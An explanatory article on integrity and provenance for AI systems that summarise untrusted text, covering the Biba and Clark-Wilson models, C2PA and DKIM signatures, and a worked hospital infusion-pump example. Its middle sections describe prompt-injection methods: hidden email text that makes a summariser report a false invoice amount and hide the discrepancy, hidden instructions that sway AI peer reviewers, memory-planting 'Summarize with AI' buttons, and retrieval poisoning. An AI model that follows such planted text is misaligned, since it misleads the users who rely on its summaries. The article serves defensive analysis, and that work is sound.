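# Data provenance and integrity guarantees for AI systems that turn untrusted inputs into trusted outputs

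## Integrity, provenance and the rule for accepting untrusted data

Data integrity means that data has changed only in permitted ways and meets its owners' rules. Data provenance is the record of where data came from and what people and programs did to it. Computer security researchers worked out the main theories of integrity in the 1970s and 1980s, for military computers and company ledgers. Those theories matter again because AI systems now read web pages, emails and reports that anyone may have written, and turn them into summaries, answers and decisions that people act on.

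An untrusted input is data that someone outside the system's control may have written or altered, though most such data is harmless. A trusted output is a result that a person or program relies on without checking it again, whatever its quality. Security engineers also use "trusted" to mean relied upon. *Security Policies*, by Anderson, Stajano and Lee, describes a computer's trusted components as the ones whose failure could breach its security policy. A transformation procedure is the program or model that turns the input into the output. If its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, it is a learned procedure, and a language model is the usual case.

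People often confuse three questions about a document: who wrote it, whether anyone has altered it since, and whether it is true. A provenance record shows who wrote it, to the extent that the people who keep the record are honest and competent. Comparing the document with an earlier copy shows whether it has changed. Neither check shows whether the document is true. A supplier can put its name to a false statement about its own product and deliver it unaltered, and an anonymous note can be right. To find out whether a stock record is true, someone has to count the stock.

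Writers also use the word "integrity" in both a narrow and a broad sense. The security technologist Bruce Schneier describes both in *The Age of Integrity*, published on Schneier on Security. In the narrow sense, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data in transit or in storage. The broad sense requires the data to be correct and accurate from collection to deletion, so it includes truth, which a computer can rarely check. Early formal work used a more modest definition. In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study for the US Air Force, Kenneth Biba compared a system that has integrity to a person who behaves consistently by some standard, whether good or bad.

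Language models make these distinctions harder to keep because they process instructions and documents as one stream of text. The application that runs the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task needs. The model then computes each token of its answer, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it. Markers show where the user's turn ends and a document begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight. But the markers are part of the same stream, and the training does not guarantee that the user's words will prevail. Any sentence in any document can therefore affect the output as an instruction would, whereas the hours-worked field in a payroll program can become a command only if the programmer made a mistake. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the failure to tell a user's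 instructions from malicious ones in the data "attribution confusion". Prompt injection exploits this failure by placing text in the data that the model follows as if its user had written it.

### Biba's model

One of Biba's examples was a database of transport routes that many unimportant programs need to read. Logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change it. The military secrecy rules of the time controlled who could see information, and a single secrecy level could not let everyone read the database while also restricting who could change it.

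Biba's remedy was a second set of levels. Each file gets an integrity level according to the damage that unauthorised changes to it could do, and each program gets one according to the trustworthiness of its user and the needs of its task. Write $il(s)$ for the level of a program $s$ and $il(o)$ for the level of a file $o$. Under what Biba called the low-water mark policy, a program that reads a file drops to the lower of the two levels:

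$$il'(s) = \min(il(s),\, il(o))$$

The program may then write only to files at or below its own level, so once it has read low-integrity data, it may no longer write high-integrity data.

MITRE's report proves that, under this rule, if information can pass from one file to another through a chain of programs, each reading one file and writing the next, the last file's integrity level is no higher than the first's. The proof makes no assumption about what the programs compute, so the guarantee holds even if they are buggy or malicious. It does depend on someone having assigned the levels correctly, as Biba acknowledged.

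Biba thought the low-water mark would behave badly in practice. A program could lose the right to write to files it needed after one careless read, and only restarting it would restore that right. He recommended a strict policy, which keeps the program's level fixed and forbids it to read data of lower integrity, so $s$ may read $o$ only if $il(s) \le il(o)$. A high-integrity program therefore cannot read much of what is on the machine. Where that was too restrictive, he offered a ring policy, under which a program may read anything but may still write only at or below its own level, and must itself validate what it has read. He left that validation to programmers and to program verification, which means proving that code does what it should.

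Many organisations follow Biba's rule without having heard of him. In Anderson and colleagues' typical example, an electricity company lets its metering and power-dispatch systems send data to the billing system, but not the reverse. They also describe LOMAC, a Linux extension that implements the low-water mark with two levels. System files are high and the network is low, so any program that receives network traffic drops to low at once. An attacker who uses that traffic to gain a command line with administrator's powers therefore still cannot use it to overwrite the password file. However, LOMAC made routine jobs such as logging awkward, requiring specially trusted code, and a virus that had infected the low side could still copy itself across the network.

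Researchers have revived the rule for AI agents, which are language models that can call tools such as email or a payment system. *SPA* (2026) restates it as a requirement that low-integrity data not influence actions that need higher-integrity inputs. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an agent may read untrusted data and keep its tools, but the system then restricts which calls it can make. The paper calls this a low watermark, which is Biba's own term.

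### Clark and Wilson's model

In their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney approached integrity from commercial practice, drawing on double-entry bookkeeping. A firm that receives $100 from a customer records the payment twice, as more cash and as less money owed to it. Different clerks keep the two books, which must balance at the end of the period. A thief who alters one book therefore needs an accomplice to alter the other. The paper prompted a workshop in October 1987, and Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) collected its results, with comments by Clark and Wilson, in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

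The model sorts data into two kinds. Constrained data items are the records whose integrity the system protects, such as account balances. Unconstrained data items are everything else, including whatever a user types or a supplier sends. Only transformation procedures may change constrained items, and integrity verification procedures check that those items are in a valid state. Nine rules, labelled C for certification or E for enforcement, govern these items and procedures.

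| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures confirm that constrained items are valid at the time of the check. |
| C2 | Transformation procedures take constrained items from one valid state to another. |
| C3 | The assignment of people to procedures keeps duties separate. |
| C4 | Every transformation procedure writes enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct the operation. |
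| C5 | A procedure that accepts an unconstrained item makes it valid or rejects it, whatever its value. |
| E1 | Only certified procedures change constrained items. |
| E2 | Users run only the procedures, on only the data, for which they have authorisation. |
| E3 | The system authenticates every user who tries to run a procedure. |
| E4 | Only a designated officer changes the authorisations. |

The machine handles enforcement each time a program runs, by looking up a list and allowing or refusing the operation. Certification happens before use and takes human judgement, since someone has to establish, for example, that a particular payroll program keeps the payroll valid. Donn Parker and Peter Neumann of SRI International, who summed up the workshop for Katzke and Ruthberg's volume, saw the split as a way to keep the certification rules few, because certification is generally much harder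 than enforcement. Clark and Wilson added that they had meant "certified" loosely. A program qualified if someone had used a method acceptable in the context to assure that it worked correctly. They did not require mathematical proof, and this matters a good deal when the procedure is a neural network.

The argument for the model is inductive. If the records start out valid and every transformation procedure preserves validity, they remain valid after any number of procedures. The verification procedure establishes that the starting state is valid, although Clark and Wilson observed that an empty database would also do, since it holds nothing that could be corrupt. They wanted the verification procedure mainly because nobody trusts controls entirely, which is why even firms with good controls balance their books every year. A proper check on an inventory system includes counting the bins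 in the storeroom, and this is the only point where the model compares records with the world outside the computer. Clark and Wilson conceded that the model works best where such a comparison is possible. They found it hard to say what integrity would mean for a forecast of the weather or an election before the event.

Separation of duty is the other link to the outside world. In the purchasing example from the workshop, one person requests goods, another issues the order, another receives the delivery and yet another authorises payment, so none of them can invent a purchase alone. Likewise, the person who writes a transformation procedure may not run it. Separation is stronger when people have different tasks and conflicting motives than when two people repeat the same task. It works only if the users are different people, and Clark and Wilson admitted that a computer has no good way to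 check whether two accounts belong to the same person.

Workshop participants called the model a useful first approximation but found it neither completely consistent nor complete. The group that worked on assurance doubted that the induction would hold for anything larger than a toy system. Another group, which worked on how records correspond to reality, suggested labelling information so that its origins could be followed from one part of an organisation to another. These labels would in effect be provenance records.

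### Rule C5 and the problem of data entry

Rule C5 applies at the moment when outside data comes in. A transformation procedure that accepts unconstrained data must perform a valid transformation, or none, for any possible value of that data. Let $s$ be the current state of the records, $u$ the incoming item, and $T(s,u)$ the state after the procedure has run. C5 then requires:

$$\text{for every valid } s \text{ and every possible } u,\quad T(s,u) \text{ is valid.}$$

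Rejection leaves the records as they were, $T(s,u)=s$, and so always satisfies the rule.

A hospital might use a small program to accept supply orders from its wards. The program checks that the quantity is a whole number between 1 and 500 and that the item code is in the catalogue. If both checks pass, it writes an order. Otherwise it writes nothing and shows an error. A careful reader can confirm from the code that no input, however long or strange, produces a malformed order, without knowing who will type it.

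The most important phrase in the rule is "any possible value". Ten thousand successful test orders do not show that a procedure handles every value, because an attacker can choose one that nobody tested. The workshop's auditing group proposed a shorter wording, under which unconstrained data becomes constrained "only through a valid TP" (a transformation procedure). This wording omits "any possible value", so readers must work out for themselves what a valid procedure has to withstand.

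"Valid" needs a specification, a precise statement of what the procedure must do. The ward program's specification covers number ranges and catalogue codes, so a nurse who types 40 in place of 4 creates a valid order for 40. C5 does not protect against that mistake, though someone at the delivery door might catch it. The rule also does not limit refusals, so a program that rejected every order would comply with it.

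Biba's proof shows that information never moves up to a higher integrity level. Yet most records that a company trusts began as something a person typed or a customer sent, so at some point data has to move up. Clark and Wilson objected that Biba leaves this step, data entry, outside the model. A program exempt from the rules has to perform it, and no axiom constrains what that program does. Their own scheme contains much of Biba's. In Katzke and Ruthberg's volume, Parker and Neumann pointed out that constrained and unconstrained items amount to two integrity levels, with a trusted process to convert one into the other. C5 adds the condition that this process must meet. Clark and Wilson's objection is slightly unfair to Biba's ring policy, which lets a program read low-integrity data and makes the program responsible for validating it, but Biba never stated what the validation had to achieve.

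The two approaches disagree over whether to guarantee the data or the procedure. Biba's restricts what may reach a high-integrity program, so nobody has to understand the program. Clark and Wilson's accepts any input, but requires someone to understand the program well enough to answer for how it handles every input. A system built to read the open web mostly has to guarantee the procedure, since nobody can vouch for the web. Labels still help show where the system takes the risky step of accepting untrusted data as trusted, but they do not perform that step. Anderson and colleagues made the same complaint about military systems that release secret information to lower levels, where trusted code often had to handle the hardest parts of the problem and the label machinery added little. For AI agents, the deliberate step from untrusted to trusted is called endorsement, and *Towards Safe Autonomy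 for Computer Use* (2026) describes a way to take it without a human in the loop.

### Four kinds of integrity

*The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, a 2025 Schneier on Security essay by Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, divides integrity into four kinds. Input integrity concerns the quality and authenticity of data that enters a system. Their example of a failure is Facebook's global outage in 2021, which began with one mistaken command that automated checks missed. Processing integrity means that the system transforms inputs into outputs correctly. They trace the North American blackout of 2003, which affected 55 million people, to a control-room process that failed to refresh. Storage integrity covers information at rest and in transmission. It failed in 2023, when a corrupted database file grounded departing flights across the United States. Contextual integrity means that information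 flows in the way people expect in its setting. A smart speaker that turns family conversation into advertising profiles violates it even if every word is accurate.

The first three kinds correspond fairly well to Clark and Wilson's rules. C5 covers input, C2 covers processing, and E1 protects stored records from unauthorised programs. Contextual integrity has no counterpart in those rules and is closer to privacy.

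Input failures are hard to tell from processing failures when a system uses a language model. Schneier and Ottenheimer list prompt injection as an input failure. They list Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, which repeated offensive text when users told it to, as a processing failure. In both cases a stranger supplied text and the system did what the text said. The label matters because the remedies differ. For input they recommend authenticating sources, signing sensor data and comparing several channels, and for processing they recommend formal verification and monitoring. A web page that carries an injected command may come from the site it claims to come from and arrive unaltered. Under C5, the fault then lies with the procedure, which accepted a value it could not handle.

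### Ten reports on an infusion pump

Suppose a hospital is considering buying a new infusion pump, a device that delivers fluid or medicine into a patient's vein at a set rate. Its staff have gathered ten reports on the pump from other hospitals, user forums and the trade press. A language model condenses them into a one-page brief for the purchasing office, where nobody will read the originals. Eight of the reports are unremarkable. A competitor of the manufacturer planted the ninth, which describes a fault the pump does not have. The tenth comes from a technician who found a real and dangerous fault that nobody else has noticed. The last two reports look much alike, since each describes a problem that the other nine do not mention.

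In Clark and Wilson's terms, the reports are unconstrained data, the model is the transformation procedure, and the brief becomes constrained data once the purchasing office relies on it. Biba's rules are of little use here. The strict policy bars a high-integrity model from reading the reports at all. The low-water-mark policy lets the model read them but gives the brief the integrity level of the least trusted report, so the purchasing office still has no brief it can trust.

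C5 would let the model read all ten reports, provided that it produces either a valid brief or none for any ten texts, including texts a competitor wrote to target this model. The hospital would first have to define "valid". It could require every statement in the brief to follow from one of the reports, but a faithful summary of the planted report would pass that test. It could require a second independent source before the model repeats a claim, much as *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) does before it gives an item in an agent's memory more authority. That would keep out the competitor's story, but also the technician's warning. The hospital could also let the model decline to write a brief whenever the reports conflict, but then anyone could block a purchase by submitting one conflicting report.

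A more ambitious specification is what *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* calls judgment integrity. The system's decision must stay the same under any added content that would not change a correct reasoner's answer. By this standard, the planted report should not change the brief, because it changes nothing about the pump, while the technician's report should change the brief a great deal. But testing the model against this standard requires already knowing which report is which. An engineer could find out by examining the pump on a bench, but a reader of the ten texts may not be able to. This leaves open what C5 should require of a model that has only the texts.

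## How an untrusted source changes an AI summary

A document passes through several programs before a model summarises it, and the document's author can influence what happens at each stage. Suppose the competitor posted the planted report on the infusion pump on a trade forum, and the hospital's software now collects reports from the web automatically.

### From the web page to the summary

The software first fetches the page. Along with it, the web server sends headers, lines of technical information that browsers read but do not display. The site's operator controls both the page and the headers, and can send one version to people and another to programs. The competitor, as a forum member, controls only the text of the post. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public crawl for instructions aimed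 at AI systems. They attributed 81% of the instructions they found to the sites' operators, 18% to contributors such as job advertisers, and 2% to people posting comments. More than half of the operators' instructions were in headers.

An extraction program then reduces the page to text. A page's code contains much that never appears on screen, such as programmers' comments and descriptions for search engines. It can also contain sentences that the page's styling hides, for instance by shrinking them or colouring them like the background. A simple extraction program discards the styling and keeps the words, so hidden sentences look the same as visible ones in its output. About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of the page that browsers never display, and styling hid many of the rest. An extraction program could keep only the text a reader would see,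 but identifying it takes effort. The researchers had to load pages in a real browser, wait 30 seconds and measure the text's size, contrast and position.

The format in which a model receives a page also affects its summary. The same researchers ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injected instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, probably because the structure shows that a sentence comes from a comment or a hidden field.

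The software next splits long documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. An author cannot choose where the splits fall but can prepare for them by writing every paragraph as an accusation that makes sense on its own. Careful authors do worse when their paragraphs depend on each other. For example, if the technician names the affected pump model in one paragraph and describes the fault in the next, the two may end up in different passages.

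In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches passages that match a question and has the model answer from them. It usually converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects, and takes the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. An author who can guess the question can write a passage that closely resembles it. Since the system usually takes only a fixed number of passages, this one can push out a legitimate one, such as a technician's warning. An attacker who adds many such passages can poison a whole collection.

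The software then assembles the prompt from its own instructions, the user's request and the chosen passages. It may add each source's title and date, which the source's author often wrote too. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues found that hidden instructions near the start of a document consistently had more influence than later ones (*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, 2026).

Any of this text can affect what the model leaves out of the summary as well as what it includes, and someone who reads only the summary cannot notice an omission.

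The last step, storage, is optional. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot can keep notes between conversations, for example about a user's preferred writing style. If a document causes the assistant to save a note that the document's publisher is reliable, the effect continues in later conversations because the assistant treats the note as the user's own preference. In Biba's terms, low-integrity data has moved into a high-integrity file.

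Microsoft (2026) found companies promoting themselves through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Ready-made tools for building the buttons are freely available. Microsoft didn't report how often the requests changed an assistant's memory. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

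Even a system that perfectly separated the user's words from the document's would accept the company's request, because these buttons put that request in the user's own turn.

### Four ways a summary can go wrong

The brief on the pump could mislead the purchasing office for four different reasons, and the remedies for them differ.

| Failure | How it arises | Example in the pump brief |
|---|---|---|
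| Injected instruction | The model follows text in a document as if its user had written it. | Hidden text in the competitor's post tells the model to ignore the other reports, and the brief omits them. |
| Judgement manipulation | Text gives no order but slants the model's assessment. | The post's confident tone leads the model to present a single complaint as an established fault. |
| Falsehood faithfully reported | A document contains a false statement, and the model repeats it accurately. | The brief states, correctly, that one report describes a fault. The pump does not have it. |
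| The model's own error | Nobody interferes, and the model gets something wrong. | The model confuses two pumps and assigns one's fault to the other. |

Someone who compared the brief with the ten reports would notice that it confused two pumps and left out most of the reports. The comparison would not reveal a false claim that the brief repeated accurately. Only examining the pump or knowing who wrote the post would help with that. The comparison can also fail to reveal judgement manipulation if the reports support every sentence and only the emphasis is wrong.

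Some real attacks fit more than one row. Hidden text can contain both an instruction to the model and the false figures to go with it, as in the following email test.

### Hidden instructions in emails and scientific papers

Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes an experiment at the security company Forcepoint. An add-in for Outlook, Microsoft's email program, sent each email's headers and body as one string to a small commercial model, claude-haiku-4-5, with a one-line instruction to summarise it. Forcepoint prepared two emails about an invoice that looked almost identical on screen. One also contained 472 characters of invisible text, with a different amount and date and an instruction not to mention the discrepancy. The recipient of that email saw 537 characters, while the model received 1,009.

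Gibney set the criteria in advance and had each email summarized ten times. All ten summaries of the clean email gave the right contact person and deadline. All ten summaries of the altered email omitted both and gave the false date and the false amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. None mentioned the hidden text or any contradiction.

Gibney's ten-out-of-ten result is less conclusive than it sounds. He set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so the ten runs were close to repetitions of a single run. He used one email and one model, in a system he calls the most vulnerable way to build a summariser. The test also combined invisible text with an instruction, so it does not show what either would do alone. It does show that a summary can be entirely wrong without giving the reader any sign of it.

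Researchers at Permiso used text in emails to make Microsoft Copilot's summaries include false alerts like those fraudsters send, according to *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026). Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem that can be solved once and left behind.

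Larger experiments come from scientific peer review, where some reviewers now ask chatbots to assess papers. Some authors hide instructions to these chatbots in their papers. Nair reports that in July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found such instructions in 17 preprints (papers posted before review) from 14 institutions in eight countries. Torrielli and colleagues measured how well the instructions work by hiding them in papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences, and giving the papers to two general-purpose chatbots. All the papers were published before November 2022, when capable language models were not yet widely available. The team ran 5,600 experiments altogether. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. The instructions could reliably change both the tone of a review and its recommendation to accept or reject. However,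 a hidden request for praise does not always raise a paper's score, and a model that detects one may lower it.

Conference organisers have also used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who use chatbots. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to upload the papers they are judging to chatbots. The Transmitter reports that for the 2026 meeting, the organisers hid instructions in papers that make a model include telltale phrases in its review. A similar effort at another conference, ICML, caught hundreds of reviewers. These checks work only because reviewers' chatbots still follow text that the reviewers cannot see.

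### Instructions on the open web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. The team first searched for typical phrases, but most of the matches were articles for researchers that only quoted such instructions. The team therefore used Google's Gemini model to sort the matches by intent, and people checked the results. Some site owners had left pranks, such as an order to change the assistant's tone, or had asked AI systems to include useful context in any summary. Others promoted their business or tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A few tried to steal data or delete files, mostly in crude ways that the team thought unlikely to work.

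The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute number, so the rise may amount to very few pages. Khodayari and colleagues checked about half of the October 2025 crawl and confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight in every million. With two more sources, they collected 15,387 instructions. About 8,900 of these were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. About 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, a job candidate or a website, which is the kind that would concern the hospital, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. Copying was common, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all cases.

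Both searches started from lists of known phrases (3,963 in Khodayari and colleagues' case), so they will have missed instructions in unusual wording. More seriously, they could not find text that slants a model's judgement without giving an order, because such text contains no typical phrase to search for. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media.

Instructions on the web succeeded at most 8% of the time, compared with 78% and 86% in peer review. The difference probably has a lot to do with how much the writer knows about the target. A site owner writes one message for any program that might read the page, whereas Torrielli and colleagues wrote for a system that they knew would be reviewing a paper. A competitor who knows that a hospital uses a model to write purchasing briefs can also tailor instructions to a known task, so the average over the whole web is a poor guide to that case.

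### Errors with no attacker

Many AI summaries are bad without anyone intending them to be. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest study of how AI assistants handle news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They judged more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

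beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of answers. A fifth of the answers contained major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because it handled sources badly. The study counts a true statement with a missing or wrong source as a problem, so 45% is not the share of answers that were false.

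The EBU saw some improvement since the BBC's first study in February 2025, though it could not compare the two sets of results directly. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published a newer round. The figures are a year old, and companies have since replaced many of the models behind these assistants.

Ordinary errors also make attacks harder to detect. If a fifth of a system's answers contain serious mistakes even without an attack, one wrong answer is poor evidence of an attack. Gibney could attribute the false invoice to the hidden text because the same model had summarised the clean email correctly every time. An investigator who suspects a document likewise needs to compare the model's output with and without the suspect text.

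### Judgement manipulation and judgement integrity

The same comparison underlies judgement integrity, the standard that the previous section considered for the pump brief. In its formal version, *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* writes $q$ for the user's request and $d$ for the untrusted data that the model has to read. $J(q,d)$ is the resulting decision, such as a score, a ranking or a choice between accepting and rejecting. An outsider changes the data by adding $\delta$, and $d \oplus \delta$ is the data with that addition. The addition is task-irrelevant if it leaves a correct reasoner's answer unchanged, and for every such $\delta$ judgement integrity requires:

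$$J(q,\, d \oplus \delta) = J(q,\, d).$$

Judgement integrity requires a model's judgements to stay the same when an untrusted source is added, but it does not require them to be accurate. A model that gives every paper six out of ten satisfies it, and so does a model that confuses two pumps in the same way with and without the untrusted source. A system therefore needs a separate check for the model's own errors.

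Injected instructions violate the condition when they change a decision, but text without instructions can violate it too. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* on more than 500 recent preprints in machine learning and related fields. Their program rewrote each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion of earlier work and conclusion. It could rephrase the methods description but could not change the experiments, tables, figures, equations or proofs. An AI reviewer then assessed the new version using official conference guidelines, and the program used the reviews to plan the next revision, for up to eight rounds.

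Across three reviewer models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini), scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of the papers gained at least one point. Polishing sentences and tidying tables raised scores relatively little. The program gained more by changing how the paper presented its relation to earlier work, or by adding analytical discussion of the same results. Attempts to argue away a weakness often backfired, but the AI reviewers sometimes treated a limitation as fixed when the paper had only discussed it.

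Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI reviews science* that AI reviewers favour papers from prestigious institutions and penalise cautious writing. The penalty for caution puts the hospital's technician at a disadvantage, because someone who has seen a fault on a single pump ought to write cautiously, while a competitor inventing a fault won't feel obliged to.

### What counts as irrelevant to a summary

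All of this depends on identifying which additions are irrelevant to the task, which is manageable for a review score but much harder for a summary.

Summaries are harder to compare than scores because two summaries can use different words and mean the same thing. Anyone testing a summariser for judgement integrity must first decide which differences matter. A change of wording presumably does not, and the mention of a new fault in the pump presumably does. Moving that mention from the last paragraph to the first is harder to classify, although it could easily change what the purchasing office decides.

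Relevance also depends on the request. If an author adds a sentence praising the paper's importance, that sentence is irrelevant to a user who wants to know how good the research is, but a good summary might well include it for a user who wants to know what the authors claim. "Summarise this paper" could mean either. The experiment by Yang and colleagues has a related problem, even though it uses scores. They accept that reviewers may give credit for clearer writing, so some of the 1.21 points may be deserved. Their rule about which sections the program could rewrite does not show how much, because a new paragraph of analysis can help a reader understand an unchanged result.

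The definition also does not specify what the "correct reasoner" knows. If it knows the truth about the pump, the competitor's post is irrelevant, and judgement integrity requires the model to detect every lie, which no reader could do from the documents alone. If the reasoner has only the ten texts, it should probably take the post into account, since a report of a fault is evidence of a fault. A model that repeats the post's story would then meet the definition, even though this is the outcome the hospital fears.

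*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* argues that naming judgement integrity is useful, despite the possible objection that the property is too vague, because it exposes a gap that existing defences overlook. Of the eleven defence systems it assesses, five partially protect the model's judgement and six give it no protection. Judgement is difficult to protect because, although a system can keep untrusted text away from the choice of which tool to call, it cannot keep a submitted paper away from the model reviewing it, since the model has to base its review on that paper.

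The reply is fair but limited. The definition works well in an experiment, where the researchers write $\delta$ themselves and know that it changes nothing of substance. It is much less useful to a deployed system, which receives $d \oplus \delta$ as one document with nothing marking where the addition begins.

Sometimes the words alone don't show whether a statement is evidence or manipulation. One of the paper's examples of manipulation is a sentence in a submission claiming that leading experts regard the submission as the best work in its field. That claim is not evidence when the submission's author makes it, but it would be evidence, though not very strong, in a letter from an independent expert. Similarly, the purchasing office would read the competitor's post quite differently if it knew who had written it.

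## What signed records of origin prove about a source

A digital signature can help the purchasing office trace where a report on the pump came from. Signing starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make two files with the same one. To sign a file, the sender combines its hash with a private key, a secret number that only the sender should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company, device or program.

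In an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, Schneier and Ottenheimer compare digital signatures to the title deed of a house. The comparison also fits the limits of signatures. Just as a buyer who has checked the deed still needs a surveyor to inspect the house, someone who has verified a signature still needs to check that the data is accurate.

### How a content credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for signed records of a file's history. C2PA calls these records manifests, or content credentials when addressing the general public. Suppose a trade magazine photographs the pump on a test bench with a camera that supports the standard.

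The camera first writes assertions, which are statements about the photograph, such as the camera's make, where the photograph was taken and whether the file is new or an edit of an older one. One assertion contains a hash of the image. C2PA calls this a hard binding because it ties the manifest to one exact file. The hash skips the part of the file where the manifest will go, since the manifest cannot contain its own hash.

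The camera then lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash for each, and signs the claim. The claim separates the signer's own assertions from those it gathered elsewhere. The assertions, the claim and the signature together form the manifest, which the camera stores inside the image file.

When the magazine's designer crops the photograph, the editing program writes a new manifest that lists the original as an ingredient. The old manifest stays in the file beside the new one. The designer may remove some of the old assertions, for instance to hide the location, but the new claim must record the removal. The standard forbids removing the list of edits or the hard binding.

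A reader's software checks all this in roughly the order that C2PA's *Content Credentials* sets out:

1. It finds the newest manifest in the file and the claim inside it.
2. It checks the signature on the claim, and whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on its list of trusted ones.
3. It checks the time-stamp, if there is one, and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.
4. It compares each assertion with the hash in the claim.
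5. It repeats the checks for the ingredients.
6. It hashes the file and compares the result with the hard binding.

If every check passes, the reader knows only that the holder of a certain key made these statements about this file. Under C2PA's guiding principles, its specifications should not include judgments about whether provenance data is "good" or "bad".

A valid signature may also not identify the author. Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA has had a default list of trusted issuers, meant for hardware and software certificates. A credential that passes a check against this list may therefore identify only a camera or an editing program. A hospital could set up its own list and add the certificates of publishers and other hospitals it deals with.

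### Credentials for plain text

Most of the reports on the pump are text, which the standard long handled poorly because a plain text file has nowhere to put a manifest. C2PA added support for plain text documents in version 2.3, published in December 2025. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, by the software company Encypher, describes three methods in the newer version 2.4. A program can append the manifest to the text as invisible characters, which survive copying and pasting. It can put the manifest, or a link to it, in a comment block of the kind programmers use. On a web page, it can put either one in the part of the code that browsers do not display. C2PA also allows manifests to be stored in a separate repository.

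The way an AI system processes documents makes these methods hard to apply. A program that extracts only visible text discards the manifest along with any hidden instructions. If the software splits a report into passages, no passage matches the hash of the whole report. The hospital's software would therefore have to check each credential as soon as it fetched the report and record the result.

Many files will reach the hospital without a credential, because signing is optional and, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip credentials from media. A missing credential is therefore little evidence of anything. C2PA also has soft bindings, which are fingerprints or invisible watermarks that let software find a lost manifest in a repository. But according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance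 and Watermarking* (2026), an attacker can craft content that matches someone else's soft binding and so inherits the history in that person's manifest. An attacker can also strip a manifest and attach a new one with altered assertions, so it matters who signed the file as well as whether the signature is valid.

### Valid signatures on false content

Email has used signatures for much longer. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sender's mail server hashes each message's body and some of its headers, signs the result and adds the signature to the message. To check the signature, the recipient's server looks up the public key in the Domain Name System (DNS) records for the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign.

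The signature belongs to the domain, so it does not show which person wrote the message. If an email carries a valid signature from a hospital's domain, the hospital's mail system sent it, unless someone has stolen the key. That system would sign mail from a careful engineer, a mistaken one or an intruder with a stolen password in the same way. Large free email providers sign messages for anyone who opens an account. The signature also covers text that the recipient can't see, so if the sender's domain had signed the altered invoice in Gibney's experiment, the invoice would have passed every check with the hidden text in it. Legitimate mail can also fail verification when a mailing list adds a line at the bottom, because the added line changes the hash.

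Nikon's Z6 III camera had a clearer failure in 2025. Nikon released firmware with C2PA signing on 27 August. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera could combine several raw images, including one taken without C2PA, and sign the result. The combined picture passed authentication checks, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), which adds that Nikon described the function as a beta version. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate issued so far (Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*).

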